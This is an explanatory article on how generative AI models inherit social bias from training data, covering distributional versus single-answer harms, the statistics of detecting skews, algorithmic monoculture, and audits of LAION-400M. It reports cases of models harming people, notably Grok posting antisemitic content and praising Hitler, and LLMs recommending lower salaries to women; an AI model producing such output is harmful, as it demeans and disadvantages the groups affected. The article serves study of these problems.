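# Inherited bias in generative AI, and why it shows only across many answers

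## What biased output is, and how harm can lie in the pattern and not in the answer

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce new text or images in response to a written request. Developers build them from very large collections of text and pictures, mostly from the web, and the models reproduce social patterns in that material, such as which jobs go with which gender. Researchers call these patterns bias when they put a group at an unfair disadvantage. Users miss much of this bias because each answer, taken alone, could also have come from a fair system.

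If someone asks an image generator for "a person, photorealistic" and receives a picture of a white woman in her twenties, nobody could reasonably object to the picture. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, sent that request 400 times to each of two commercial generators and classified the results with face-analysis software. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced women 99% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced men 64% of the time. Across 3,200 pictures made with this prompt and three similar ones, the software classified about 96% of the people as white. It classified none of the faces in the Google model's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian. A user who sees only one picture cannot know this, because the pattern appears only across many pictures.

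### How a generative model draws an answer

A large language model (LLM) generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. After each example, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine its predictions, and the predictions improve. The trained model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, so "right" might get a high probability and "around" or "back" lower ones. It draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get different answers. Text-to-image models, which make a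 picture from a written request, learn how pixels relate to one another and to captions, and their results also vary from one run to the next.

For any request, a model has a range of possible answers, each with its own probability. This range is called the output distribution. For example, a model might continue "The surgeon put down" with "his" 80% of the time and "her" 20% of the time. About four in five users would then read about a man, but no user would see the 80% figure.

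*Counting Worlds Branching Time Semantics for post-hoc Bias Mitigation in generative AI* (2026) gives a toy example of how such a skew can pass from data to output. The training set holds 20 pictures, 15 of men and five of women. If the model copies that ratio, 12 requests for a picture of an engineer will produce nine men and three women. Deleting any six of the nine pictures of men would leave an even split, so no single picture can be picked out as the biased one. Some real models show bias amplification, meaning that their output is more skewed than their training data.

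Training also happens in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of general-purpose AI. This produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. OpenAI (2023) explained that the base version of GPT-4, given the words "write a story about a princess", would usually just extend the sentence. It also had no safeguards against producing hateful material.

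Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. People write sample answers and rate the model's attempts, and further training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Developers also use this stage to teach the model to decline harmful requests. Pretraining and post-training both change the output distribution, so a skew in the finished product may come from the web, the raters' preferences, or both.

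### What counts as bias

*Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) quotes a much-used definition from Friedman and Nissenbaum, who wrote in 1996 that biased computer systems "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favor of others. An occasional unlucky answer does not meet this definition, because the discrimination must be systematic. It must also be unfair, and the standard for judging fairness has to come from outside the output.

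Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, offer one such standard, adapted from political philosophy. They separate the factors that can justify treating people differently, which they write as d, from the morally arbitrary ones, written as s. In salary advice, d might cover occupation and experience, and s might be gender. Let b be the benefit or harm that a person gets from the system, and F the distribution of b. The system is fair if

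F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

for every level of d and any two groups s and s′. In words, people who are alike in the respects that matter should face the same spread of outcomes, whichever group they belong to. Both sides of the equation are distributions. One answer is a single draw from one side, and it can neither satisfy the condition nor break it.

The equation suits requests that reveal who is asking or who is being discussed. When a request leaves identity open, as "a person" does, an evaluator has to pick a reference distribution, the mix of outputs against which to judge the model. This could be equal shares or census figures, which can differ. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) generated portraits of hospital staff with six image models in *Beyond the Prompt*, and every portrait of a nurse showed a woman. Women make up 87% of registered nurses in the US, according to the official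 figures that Gupta and Brown (2026) used in *Newer Is Not Fairer*. The models missed the workforce share by 13 percentage points and an even split by 50. One of the six, FLUX.1-dev, made 77% of its surgeons women, against 22% in the US workforce, and so overshot both standards. For other jobs, the choice of standard hardly matters. Women are 48% of US scientists, yet the four versions of the Stable Diffusion image model that Gupta and Brown tested showed a woman in only 1% to 18% of their pictures of scientists. Whether pictures should mirror the workforce or improve on it is a moral question that counting can't settle.

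Whether a model appears biased also depends on the request. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, gave one small LLM several kinds of writing task about Christian and Muslim men and women, and counted stereotyped keywords against a 5% threshold. The model exceeded the threshold for all four groups when asked to continue a story, but for none when asked to write a personnel memo. An auditor who tried only one of these tasks could have reported in good faith that the model was biased or that it was not. Wording also affected the portraits of "a person". When Balestri changed the phrase to "someone", OpenAI's model went from 64% men to 72.5% women. A claim that a model is biased is therefore incomplete unless it names the requests and the standard used.

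### Kinds of harm

Researchers commonly sort the harms of bias by what a group loses. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) defines representational harm as negative, stereotypical, denigrating or otherwise unfair portrayal of someone on the basis of identity. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021), which follows a 2017 framework by Kate Crawford, lists under-representation alongside stereotyping as a harm of this kind. Allocational harm is the inequitable distribution of resources, opportunities or services, such as loans and jobs. Representational harm can lead to allocational harm, for example if a stereotype about who makes a good engineer affects who gets hired, but Rauh and colleagues treat unfair portrayal as damaging in its own right. They also discuss a related idea, capability fairness, which covers cases where a model performs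 a task less well for one group, for instance by answering questions about its members less accurately.

They also distinguish instance harms from distributional harms. An instance harm comes from one output that is harmful by itself, such as a slur. Distributional harm comes from many outputs taken together. They point out that the sentence "he was a doctor" harms nobody, but a model that refers to doctors as men more often than as any other gender, when the context leaves gender open, may be doing distributional harm. The idea is slightly older than their paper. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) separated "pointwise" from "distributional" stereotyping and gave the example of a storytelling program whose villains are always male. Gender imbalances also appear in apparently innocent material. The University of Washington (2026) reported that in stories about talking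 animals by six leading models, 41% of the characters were male and 2% female.

The two harms call for different targets. A developer can reasonably try to drive the number of slurs to zero, but driving "he was a doctor" to zero would only replace one skew with another, so the target there has to be a proportion or a comparison between groups. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which introduced a DeepMind chatbot called Sparrow, acknowledged that rules about individual answers can miss harm in the overall pattern. If Sparrow obeyed its rule against stereotypes, it would never claim that women make poor scientists, but it could still rarely mention a woman when users asked about notable scientists. The paper also cites earlier findings that reducing instance harms such as toxic language can make distributional harms worse.

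### Two reasons why one answer can look fine

Distributional harm here covers two situations that are easy to confuse. Sometimes the harm exists only in the pattern across many answers, and sometimes a particular person gets worse treatment but the evidence of it appears only across many answers.

Any harm from the picture of a male doctor is aggregate. The user asked for a doctor and got one, no woman lost anything through that picture, and a perfectly balanced model would show a male doctor about half the time. Seeing every other answer would not show the user that this one had wronged them. The harm would come from the proportion of male doctors across many answers, and it would fall on women as a group, or on a public that repeatedly sees the same kind of doctor.

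In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent four LLMs 80,000 requests for help with a job negotiation, varying only the candidate's first name and pronouns. All four models recommended higher target salaries for men. The average gap was smallest for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate for. They ranked parental leave and remote work higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men. Born and colleagues describe the recommendations as "individually plausible yet systematically different across otherwise identical users".

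A woman who receives the lower figure has grounds for complaint, whatever happens to other women, but she has nothing to compare it with. Born and colleagues observe that an employer that pays men and women differently usually holds the records that would show it. A candidate, however, cannot see the advice that an otherwise identical man received, and both figures look sensible for the job.

The model draws its answers at random from a range, and the ranges for men and women overlap, so some women get higher figures than some men. One conversation therefore can't show that this woman would have received a better number under a man's name. But the experiment shows that her odds were worse, and that is enough to count as unfair under the standard of Truong and colleagues, which compares spreads of outcomes.

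Such advice seems biased even if the models are only predicting what men and women want on average, though this is open to dispute. Born and colleagues argue that the candidates had expressed no preferences, and that applying a group average to such a person is statistical discrimination even when the average is accurate. Average preferences may partly explain the advice about flexible hours, which many people value, but they explain a lower salary target less well. The effect of the advice is more uncertain, because the experiment did not measure what people did with it. It is therefore an inference that a lower target leads to lower pay, which would make this an allocational harm in the full sense.

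### Bias that a single answer shows

Bias in generative AI can be visible and harmful in a single answer, which is called instance harm, as well as in a pattern across many. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler in posts on the social network X and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. The bias was clear from individual posts, and *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (Burke, 2025) reported complaints and the removal of posts within days. xAI apologized and blamed a software update, according to *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (AFP, 2025). The company had recently told the chatbot not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) concluded that both Grok's instructions and the material it drew on had probably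 contributed, so the episode is a poor example of bias inherited from data alone.

Milder cases can also be visible in one answer. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* gives the example of a model that, when asked what a family is, answers that it is a man and a woman who get married and have children. The reply contains no insult, but it is worded as a definition of all families and leaves out single parents, same-sex couples and couples without children. A reader can find the fault without seeing a second reply because the definition itself excludes these families, whereas "He was a doctor" makes no claim about other doctors.

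An instance harm is not always obvious from the words alone. Rauh and colleagues give the example "They should all be killed", which looks like a call to violence until one reads the sentence before it, about a batch of software experiments with a bug in them. Judging a single answer sometimes requires reading the rest of the conversation, but not other people's conversations.

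## Why one user cannot see the skew: the arithmetic of samples and comparisons

Suppose a model depicts doctors as men 90% of the time and a fair model would do so 50% of the time. A user asks for a story about a doctor and gets a man. The skewed model is 1.8 times as likely as the fair one to give that answer (0.9/0.5). This number, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the answer points to a skew. A user who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of a skew at 64% (1.8/2.8). Even when the skew is this severe, one answer gives the user only slightly more information about whether it exists.

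### How many answers a user would need

If each answer is an independent draw, the ratios multiply. Five male doctors in a row give 1.8 to the fifth power, or about 19 to 1 in favor of a skew, and six give about 34 to 1. The skewed model will also occasionally produce a woman, and each one divides the combined ratio by five, because the fair model is five times as likely to produce one (0.5/0.1).

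Logarithms make the average progress easy to calculate, since they turn multiplication into addition. Let p be the model's true share of men and q the reference share. Each answer then adds, on average,

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

to the logarithm of the total. The first term is the contribution of a male doctor, weighted by how often one appears, and the second is that of a female doctor. This average is the expected log likelihood ratio, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For p = 0.9 and q = 0.5 it equals 0.368. Evidence of 20 to 1 requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, so the user needs roughly 3.0/0.368, or 8 answers. Individual users may need more or fewer, depending on luck.

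| Men among the model's doctors | Likelihood ratio from one male doctor | Answers needed for 20 to 1, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 | 8 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 23 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 150 |
| 55% | 1.1 | 600 |
| 51% | 1.02 | 15,000 |

Near an even split, D is roughly 2(p − 0.5)², so halving the skew quadruples the number of answers needed.

The same formula applies to Balestri's pictures of "a person". A user would need about five pictures to detect the 99% share of women from Google's generator, but about 75 to detect the 64% share of men from OpenAI's. So a user who repeats a request can catch the largest skews. But people rarely ask for the same thing eight times, and when they do, they often ask within one conversation. Those answers are not independent, because the model generates each one from the text that came before it.

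*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes a language model as a tree of every text it could produce, with each new word branching into possible continuations. A conversation follows one path through the tree. When Rios-Sialer asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse, the typical story had a female nurse in a heterosexual relationship. When the opening words made the nurse a man, same-sex relationships became more common. A reader who received one story about a male nurse and his husband could not have learned that the model linked the two traits, because seeing the link requires comparing stories from different branches.

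### Comparing two groups of users

Detecting unequal treatment takes more data, because the investigator has to estimate two rates. Suppose a model suggests a management career in 12% of its answers to men and 10% of its answers to otherwise identical women. The usual formula for the number of answers needed from each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value z₁ = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when no gap exists, and z₂ = 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (its power). With rates of 10% and 12%, n is about 3,800 answers per group.

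The formula comes from the standard error of the observed gap, which is the typical size of its chance variation and equals √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n). To limit false alarms, an investigator ignores any observed gap smaller than 1.96 standard errors. The real gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors wide for the observed gap to exceed that threshold four times out of five. Setting 2.8 standard errors equal to 0.02 and solving gives the required n.

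Larger gaps take far fewer answers to detect. About 200 per group would reveal a difference between 10% and 20%, while a difference between 10% and 11% needs about 14,700. If a man and a woman each made 50 requests and compared their answers, they would expect about six management suggestions for him and five for her, and chance could easily reverse the order.

### Small differences across a large service

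Now suppose that one group gets a bad answer 10.1% of the time and another 10% of the time. The difference is one answer in a thousand. A person in the first group who asked ten relevant questions a day would get one extra bad answer about every 100 days, and could not tell it from the others. An experiment would need about 1.4 million answers per group to detect the gap with the same reliability as before.

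In a widely used service, this difference can still add up to a large total. In 2026, CTV News reported OpenAI's announcement that it had passed one billion active users, and in September OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the weekly figure at 1.2 billion. If half of those users belonged to the disadvantaged group and each asked one relevant question a week, the group would receive 600,000 additional worse answers every week. Only the user count in this example is real. The importance of such a total would also depend on the kind of answer, since a slightly duller story harms a person less than a lower salary target.

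### Why one model differs from many authors

Human writers have leanings too, and a reader cannot infer a novelist's habits from one male doctor. But if a thousand people each write a story about a doctor, their leanings will partly cancel because some will favor men and others women, whereas one model writing all thousand stories will bring the same leaning to each.

A simple formula shows how far cancellation goes. Let σ be the typical size of one writer's leaning, N the number of writers, and ρ the correlation between their leanings, from 0 for none to 1 for identical. The typical leaning of the whole collection is then

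σ × √(1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ)

If σ is 20 percentage points, a thousand independent writers would produce a collection that leans by about 0.6 points. If the writers' leanings had a correlation of 0.2, the collection would lean by about 9 points, and adding more writers would hardly reduce that. A collection written by one model would lean by the full 20. These numbers are invented, but they show why variety among human writers protects only against leanings they do not share. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, stress that human errors are also correlated, citing research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent.

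Averaging answers from several models reduces error less than averaging independent sources would, because the models' errors are correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Under the formula above, averaging three independent sources of equal quality would shrink the typical error by 42%. With a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, the reduction would be 32%, and with a correlation of 0.77 it would be only 8%.

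Multiple-choice tests show the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Voting can remove errors only when the models make different ones, and a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

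None of these tests measured how models portray social groups, so they are only indirect evidence about bias. Creative writing is a closer comparison. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 604 compared time to a river, though any one of them would have seemed a perfectly good metaphor to a user who saw only that answer.

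Schaeffer and colleagues were in fact criticizing the idea that such convergence is well established. They were responding to *Artificial Hivemind*, in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that different models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Jiang and colleagues scored pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas also exceeded 0.8, because they answered the same request. The original pairs still exceeded it two to three times as often, so some real convergence remained. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the river is an extreme example.

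### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this can make decisions worse overall, even when the algorithm is better than each human it replaces.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second must take the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm instead had an independent ranking of equal accuracy, it could hire its own first choice whenever the two rankings disagreed about the best candidate. Under the conditions they set out, that first choice is better on average than a second choice, so an independent ranking has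 value beyond its accuracy. If the algorithm is only modestly more accurate than the humans, each firm still gains by adopting it, whatever the other does, but the two hires are worse in total than if both firms had kept their human evaluators.

The size of this loss is disputed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derived a limit on it for a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

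Philosophers have worried more about the people whom a shared algorithm rejects. Hedden and Raghavan trace this objection to Kathleen Creel and several co-authors, including Deborah Hellman. An applicant rejected because of one hiring manager's odd prejudice loses one job, but if a screening program has the same prejudice, the applicant could lose every job for which employers use it. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring this effect by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if failures were unrelated. If two employers each reject half of all applicants independently, 25% of applicants will be rejected by both. If the employers use identical software, that share rises to 50%, so the measure is 2.

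In experiments with US census data and German credit records, Bommasani and colleagues found that models generally failed the same people more often when they had trained on the same examples than when they had trained on separate samples from the same source. Error rates were nearly identical, so checking each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. In one test with photographs, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on a shared base.

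Variety among employers helps applicants because some firms discriminate more than others. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant whom one firm treated unfairly might do better at the next. Kim and colleagues simulated what happens when firms use LLMs to rank résumés and interview the top quarter. With 20 firms deciding independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% got none.

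Hedden and Raghavan object that interviews matter mainly because they lead to jobs. If three people compete for two jobs, one will be left without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Sharing one may change who that is, but they find no general reason to expect more exclusion of any one social group. Sharing would guarantee that a group suffered if every available algorithm ranked some group last. If none did, sharing would prevent the exclusion of an entire group, which could still happen by chance with a mixture of algorithms.

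This is a good reply for jobs, but it is weaker for stories and pictures, which have no fixed number of places. A male doctor in one user's picture does not leave a vacancy for a woman in someone else's. Hedden and Raghavan accept a similar point about film prizes, where every jury could choose the same actor, so a shared ranking would probably exclude more people. They also suggest that competition would lead juries to choose different actors, and that writers who use generative AI may have the same incentive to stand out. Someone who asks a chatbot for a bedtime story probably has little such incentive.

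Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture could also make discrimination easier to find and correct, because outcomes depend on one algorithm. An auditor can measure a model's leaning by sending it 3,800 requests from each of two groups in an afternoon, but could hardly give a human author the same request thousands of times.

### Which distribution to compare with

The calculations about doctors used equal shares as the reference. An investigator could instead use the shares among all adults or among people in the job, but would then also have to choose a country. Comparing the model's answers with its training data shows whether it copied a skew or added to it, but a model that exactly reproduced the skew in sexist training data would pass this test. Comparing them with a sample of human writing shows whether the model is more skewed than the people it might replace.

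The human comparison is the hardest to make, because people have to answer the same requests as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues criticize Jiang and colleagues for lacking such a baseline. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) collected one by giving standard creativity tests to people and many LLMs. The models' responses resembled one another much more than the people's did, even after Wenger and Kenett controlled for differences in structure.

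A common measure of the gap between an output distribution P and a reference Q is the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum is over all groups x. The factor of one half prevents double counting, since a surplus of one group is always a shortage of others. The result ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and it equals the share of answers that would have to change group for the two to match. If 70% of the people in a model's answers are from one group and 10% are from each of three others, the distance from equal shares of 25% is ½ × (0.45 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.45.

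Suppose that women make up 25% of the engineers in a model's training data and 25% of those in its pictures. The pictures match the training data but are 25 percentage points away from equal shares. With a tolerance of five points, they are unbiased relative to the training data and clearly biased relative to equal shares. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model failed both standards. About 10% of the engineers in its pictures were women, against 25% in its training data, which put the pictures about 15 points from the data and 40 from equal shares.

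Total variation distance has two limitations for audits. It doesn't measure direction, so a model that shows 10% women and one that shows 90% women are equally far from an even split. It also tends to make a model look more skewed than it is when the sample is small. One picture is 100% male or 100% female, so its distance from an even split is always 0.5, even if the model is perfectly balanced. For a balanced model, the average distance is about 0.12 with ten pictures and about 0.01 with a thousand.

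Smith and colleagues reviewed research on image models and found that authors rarely defended their choice of reference. Many measured the distance to an ideal without saying how close was close enough. One exception compared 43 occupations with US workforce figures and found only eight within five percentage points. Smith and colleagues argue that anyone who claims fairness should set such a tolerance in advance and allow for sampling error. Very large samples also need a tolerance, because with millions of answers almost any gap, however trivial, will be statistically significant.

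### Testing many groups and reporting only the gaps

An auditor who compares enough groups will find differences even where none exist. Suppose a model treats everyone alike, and the auditor runs 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Comparing every pair among ten nationalities takes 45 tests, which would produce about two false alarms on average. If the auditor published only those results, they would look like evidence of bias.

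Reporting only significant gaps also exaggerates the real ones. If the auditor in the earlier example, with true rates of 10% and 12%, collects only 500 answers per group, an observed gap must reach about 3.9 percentage points to count as significant, nearly twice the true gap. The test will miss the difference about five times out of six, and when it detects the difference, the published figure will be far too large.

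The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 20 tests, each must meet a level of 0.25% instead of 5%. This stricter level increases the sample needed to detect a difference between 10% and 12% with 80% power from 3,800 answers per group to about 7,300. Auditors can limit the increase by choosing a few comparisons before they see the data. They can also publish every comparison they made, including those that showed no gap, so that readers can judge the results for themselves.

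Users' reports have the same problem on a larger scale. If a million people each ask a perfectly balanced model for six doctors, about 15,600 of them will see only men, and as many will see only women. Some of them may post their results, while people who got an ordinary mixture have little reason to. Such posts can suggest what to test, but they can't show how often the model produces each result.

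## What audits of training data show about where the skew comes from

A skew in a model's answers can come from the world itself, from what people choose to publish about it, or from training. To separate these causes, researchers have to compare the model's output with its training data. Most companies keep that data secret, so the best evidence comes from a few public collections and the models trained on them.

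### Why learning from word patterns absorbs stereotypes

Language models learn a great deal from co-occurrence, which is how often words appear near one another. In English text, "nurse" appears near "hospital" more often than near "theater", and tends to appear in sentences with "she" or "her".

Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that a model trained only on statistical patterns in text has no way to tell which of them are acceptable to use. He gives three statements that are statistically true of American nurses today: they work in healthcare, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word "nurse" means. The second just happens to be true, and relying on it wrongs nobody. The third also happens to be true, but a party guest who met a man in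 a suit and a woman in a dress, and guessed from their clothes that she was the likelier nurse, would be relying on a stereotype. In the training text, all three facts take the same form, as words that tend to appear together.

Models also learn indirect links between words, so weakening the direct link between "nurse" and "she" would not be enough to remove the skew. Resnik gives the example of *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae, which rarely appear in the same text but often appear near the word "outnumbered", so a model can connect them. A model could similarly link nurses with women through words for clothes, pay or family life.

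In the comments on Language Log's *Stochastic parrots extended*, a 2024 blog post about a draft of the paper, one reader objected to the party example. If most nurses are women and most surgeons are men, he wrote, it is reasonable to think that a woman at a party of nurses and surgeons is probably a nurse. Resnik replied that this was a subtler case than firmly concluding that she is a nurse, and compared it to a bank's decision about a loan. Even if members of some group defaulted more often, a bank could not acceptably refuse an applicant for that reason alone, because a probability based only on group membership ignores the applicant's many other properties.

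This is a good reply for loans, and it fits the standard of Truong and colleagues, which compares people who are alike in relevant respects. It helps less with a request for a picture of "a nurse", because the request describes no particular person whose other properties the model could consider, yet the model has to show somebody. The dispute is once again about which proportions the model should aim for.

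Resnik's claim that models absorb stereotypes along with everything else is easier to support than his claim that they cannot tell stereotypes from the rest. He acknowledges that he has not proved the stronger claim, and there is some reason to doubt it. People write "male nurse" but have little reason to write "healthcare nurse", and they argue about stereotypes at length in print. A model could in principle learn from such text that gender is not part of the definition of "nurse". Resnik answers that asking a model about the difference would settle little, because a model can describe a stereotype correctly and still have it in its internal representations.

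Researchers can test the weaker claim, that models absorb whatever patterns their training data contain. If it is true, models' associations should follow the co-occurrences in that data, whether or not those are harmful.

### The people in LAION-400M

The largest check of this kind used LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Developers have used it to train versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues recovered about 376 million of the pictures for *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025). They used software to find the people in them and label nearly 200 million people by perceived gender and by perceived race or ethnicity.

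About 42% of the people appeared to be men and 35% women, and the software could not assign the rest to either group. White people made up about 28%, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the people showed no clear sign of race or ethnicity.

Girrbach and colleagues then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime, such as "thief", "fraud" and "arrest". For each group they calculated

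Δ = (share of the pictures with crime words) / (share of the whole collection) − 1

A value of zero means that a group appears beside crime words as often as expected from its share of the collection. Men were over-represented by 57%, Black people by 51% and Middle Eastern people by 206%. At 206%, a group that made up 2% of the collection would make up about 6% of the pictures with crime words. Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian people were over-represented by between 13% and 20%, while White and East Asian people were under-represented by 22%.

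These figures do not show which people the captions describe as criminals. The word list includes "acquittal" and "prosecution", and a caption describes a whole picture, so the person in it could be a lawyer, a victim or an actor. But if Resnik is right, a model that learns from co-occurrence can come to associate a group with crime even if many of the pictures show people who did nothing wrong.

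The captions also differed in tone. Among captions that were not neutral, 33% of those for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% for pictures of women. The negative share was highest for pictures of Middle Eastern people, at 40%.

These findings depend on the software's gender labels, so two people independently labeled 648 of the images to check them. When they and the software both assigned a gender, it was always the same one. In some cases they chose "unclear" or "mixed" where the software had assigned a gender, sometimes because it had based its label on the clothing of a person who was mostly hidden.

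Race and ethnicity were harder to label. Girrbach and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.638 between the software and the people and 0.654 between the two people, so the software agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other, but neither figure is very high. Both sets of labels could also reflect the same stereotypes. The race classifier's developers chose its training pictures partly by searching captions for related countries and terms, so it may work best on people who look the way the web usually presents their group.

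The labels are good enough to compare totals over millions of pictures, especially for gender. But they describe how people look to others, so they cannot be used to establish anyone's identity or to count people who are neither men nor women.

### How well the data predict the models

To link the collection to the models, Girrbach and colleagues used thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the captions containing it and kept those whose pictures showed only men or only women. They measured bias in the data as the share of these pictures that showed women.

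They measured bias in CLIP by testing how much more closely each word matched pictures of women than pictures of men. For two early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, they requested pictures of each kind of person and counted the women. They then fitted a straight line that predicted the model's bias for each word from the bias in the data. The usual measure of such a fit is

R² = 1 − (variance the line leaves unexplained) / (total variance)

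R² is 1 if every word falls exactly on the line, and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average would. For one CLIP model, R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the test pictures, and was highest with pictures from LAION-400M itself. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that simple co-occurrence predicts 60% to 70% of the gender bias in the models.

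The 60% to 70% figure is an R², which describes only how well the line predicts differences between words. It doesn't show how much of the bias came from the data and how much from the model. R² can be high even if the model amplifies the bias in its data. Suppose a model showed women exactly half as often as the data did, for every word. All the words would fall on a straight line and R² would be 1, even though the model had made women much scarcer.

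The remaining 30% to 40% also has no single explanation. Fitting curves instead of straight lines raised R² by only one to three percentage points, so the shape of the relationship accounts for little of it. Girrbach and colleagues think indirect co-occurrence, of the kind Resnik describes, is a more promising explanation, and that details of training may also matter. For Stable Diffusion, some of the mismatch may arise because the model was trained on parts of LAION-5B, while the audit used the smaller LAION-400M as a stand-in.

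The fit is also a correlation. Similar stereotypes appear all over the web, so a model trained on entirely different web pictures might have fitted LAION-400M fairly well too. To get stronger evidence of cause, researchers would have to change the data and retrain the model.

The same analysis was inconclusive for race and ethnicity because too few captions combined the chosen words with people who were not white. The collection contained so few people from some groups that the method could not measure what a model had learned about them, so the result is not evidence against inherited racial bias.

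### Bias amplification and what captions leave out

To measure bias amplification, let G be the percentage of women in a model's pictures of an occupation, and T the percentage in the training pictures. A common formula is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

The vertical bars mean that only the distance from an even split counts, whichever gender is in the majority. For the engineers in the previous section, with T at 25 and G at 10, A is 40 − 25, or 15 percentage points. A negative value means the model has reduced the skew.

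Seshadri, Singh and Elazar applied this measure to Stable Diffusion and 62 occupations in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023). For each occupation, they generated 500 pictures with each of four requests, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation. The average amplification was 12.57 points across occupations where the majority gender was the same in the training data and the output.

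This is puzzling because training rewards a model for fitting its data. Seshadri and colleagues found much of the explanation in the captions. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of captions for pictures of female mechanics specified gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. A request for "a mechanic" doesn't specify gender, so it most resembles the captions that don't either, and the pictures with those captions contain fewer women.

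Suppose the training data held 100 pictures of mechanics, 20 of women and 80 of men. At the rates above, about 6 of the women and 56 of the men would have captions that did not state their gender. Women would be 20% of all the mechanics but only about 10% of those with gender-neutral captions. A model that exactly reproduced the gender ratio in the pictures with neutral captions would show about 10% women, and a researcher who compared this with the full collection would conclude that the model had amplified the bias by about 10 points.

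Among the training pictures of engineers, women made up 40% of those whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of those whose captions did not. When a prompt asked for an engineer without mentioning gender, 10% of the model's pictures showed women, so the model had not amplified the skew in the training pictures whose captions most resembled the prompt.

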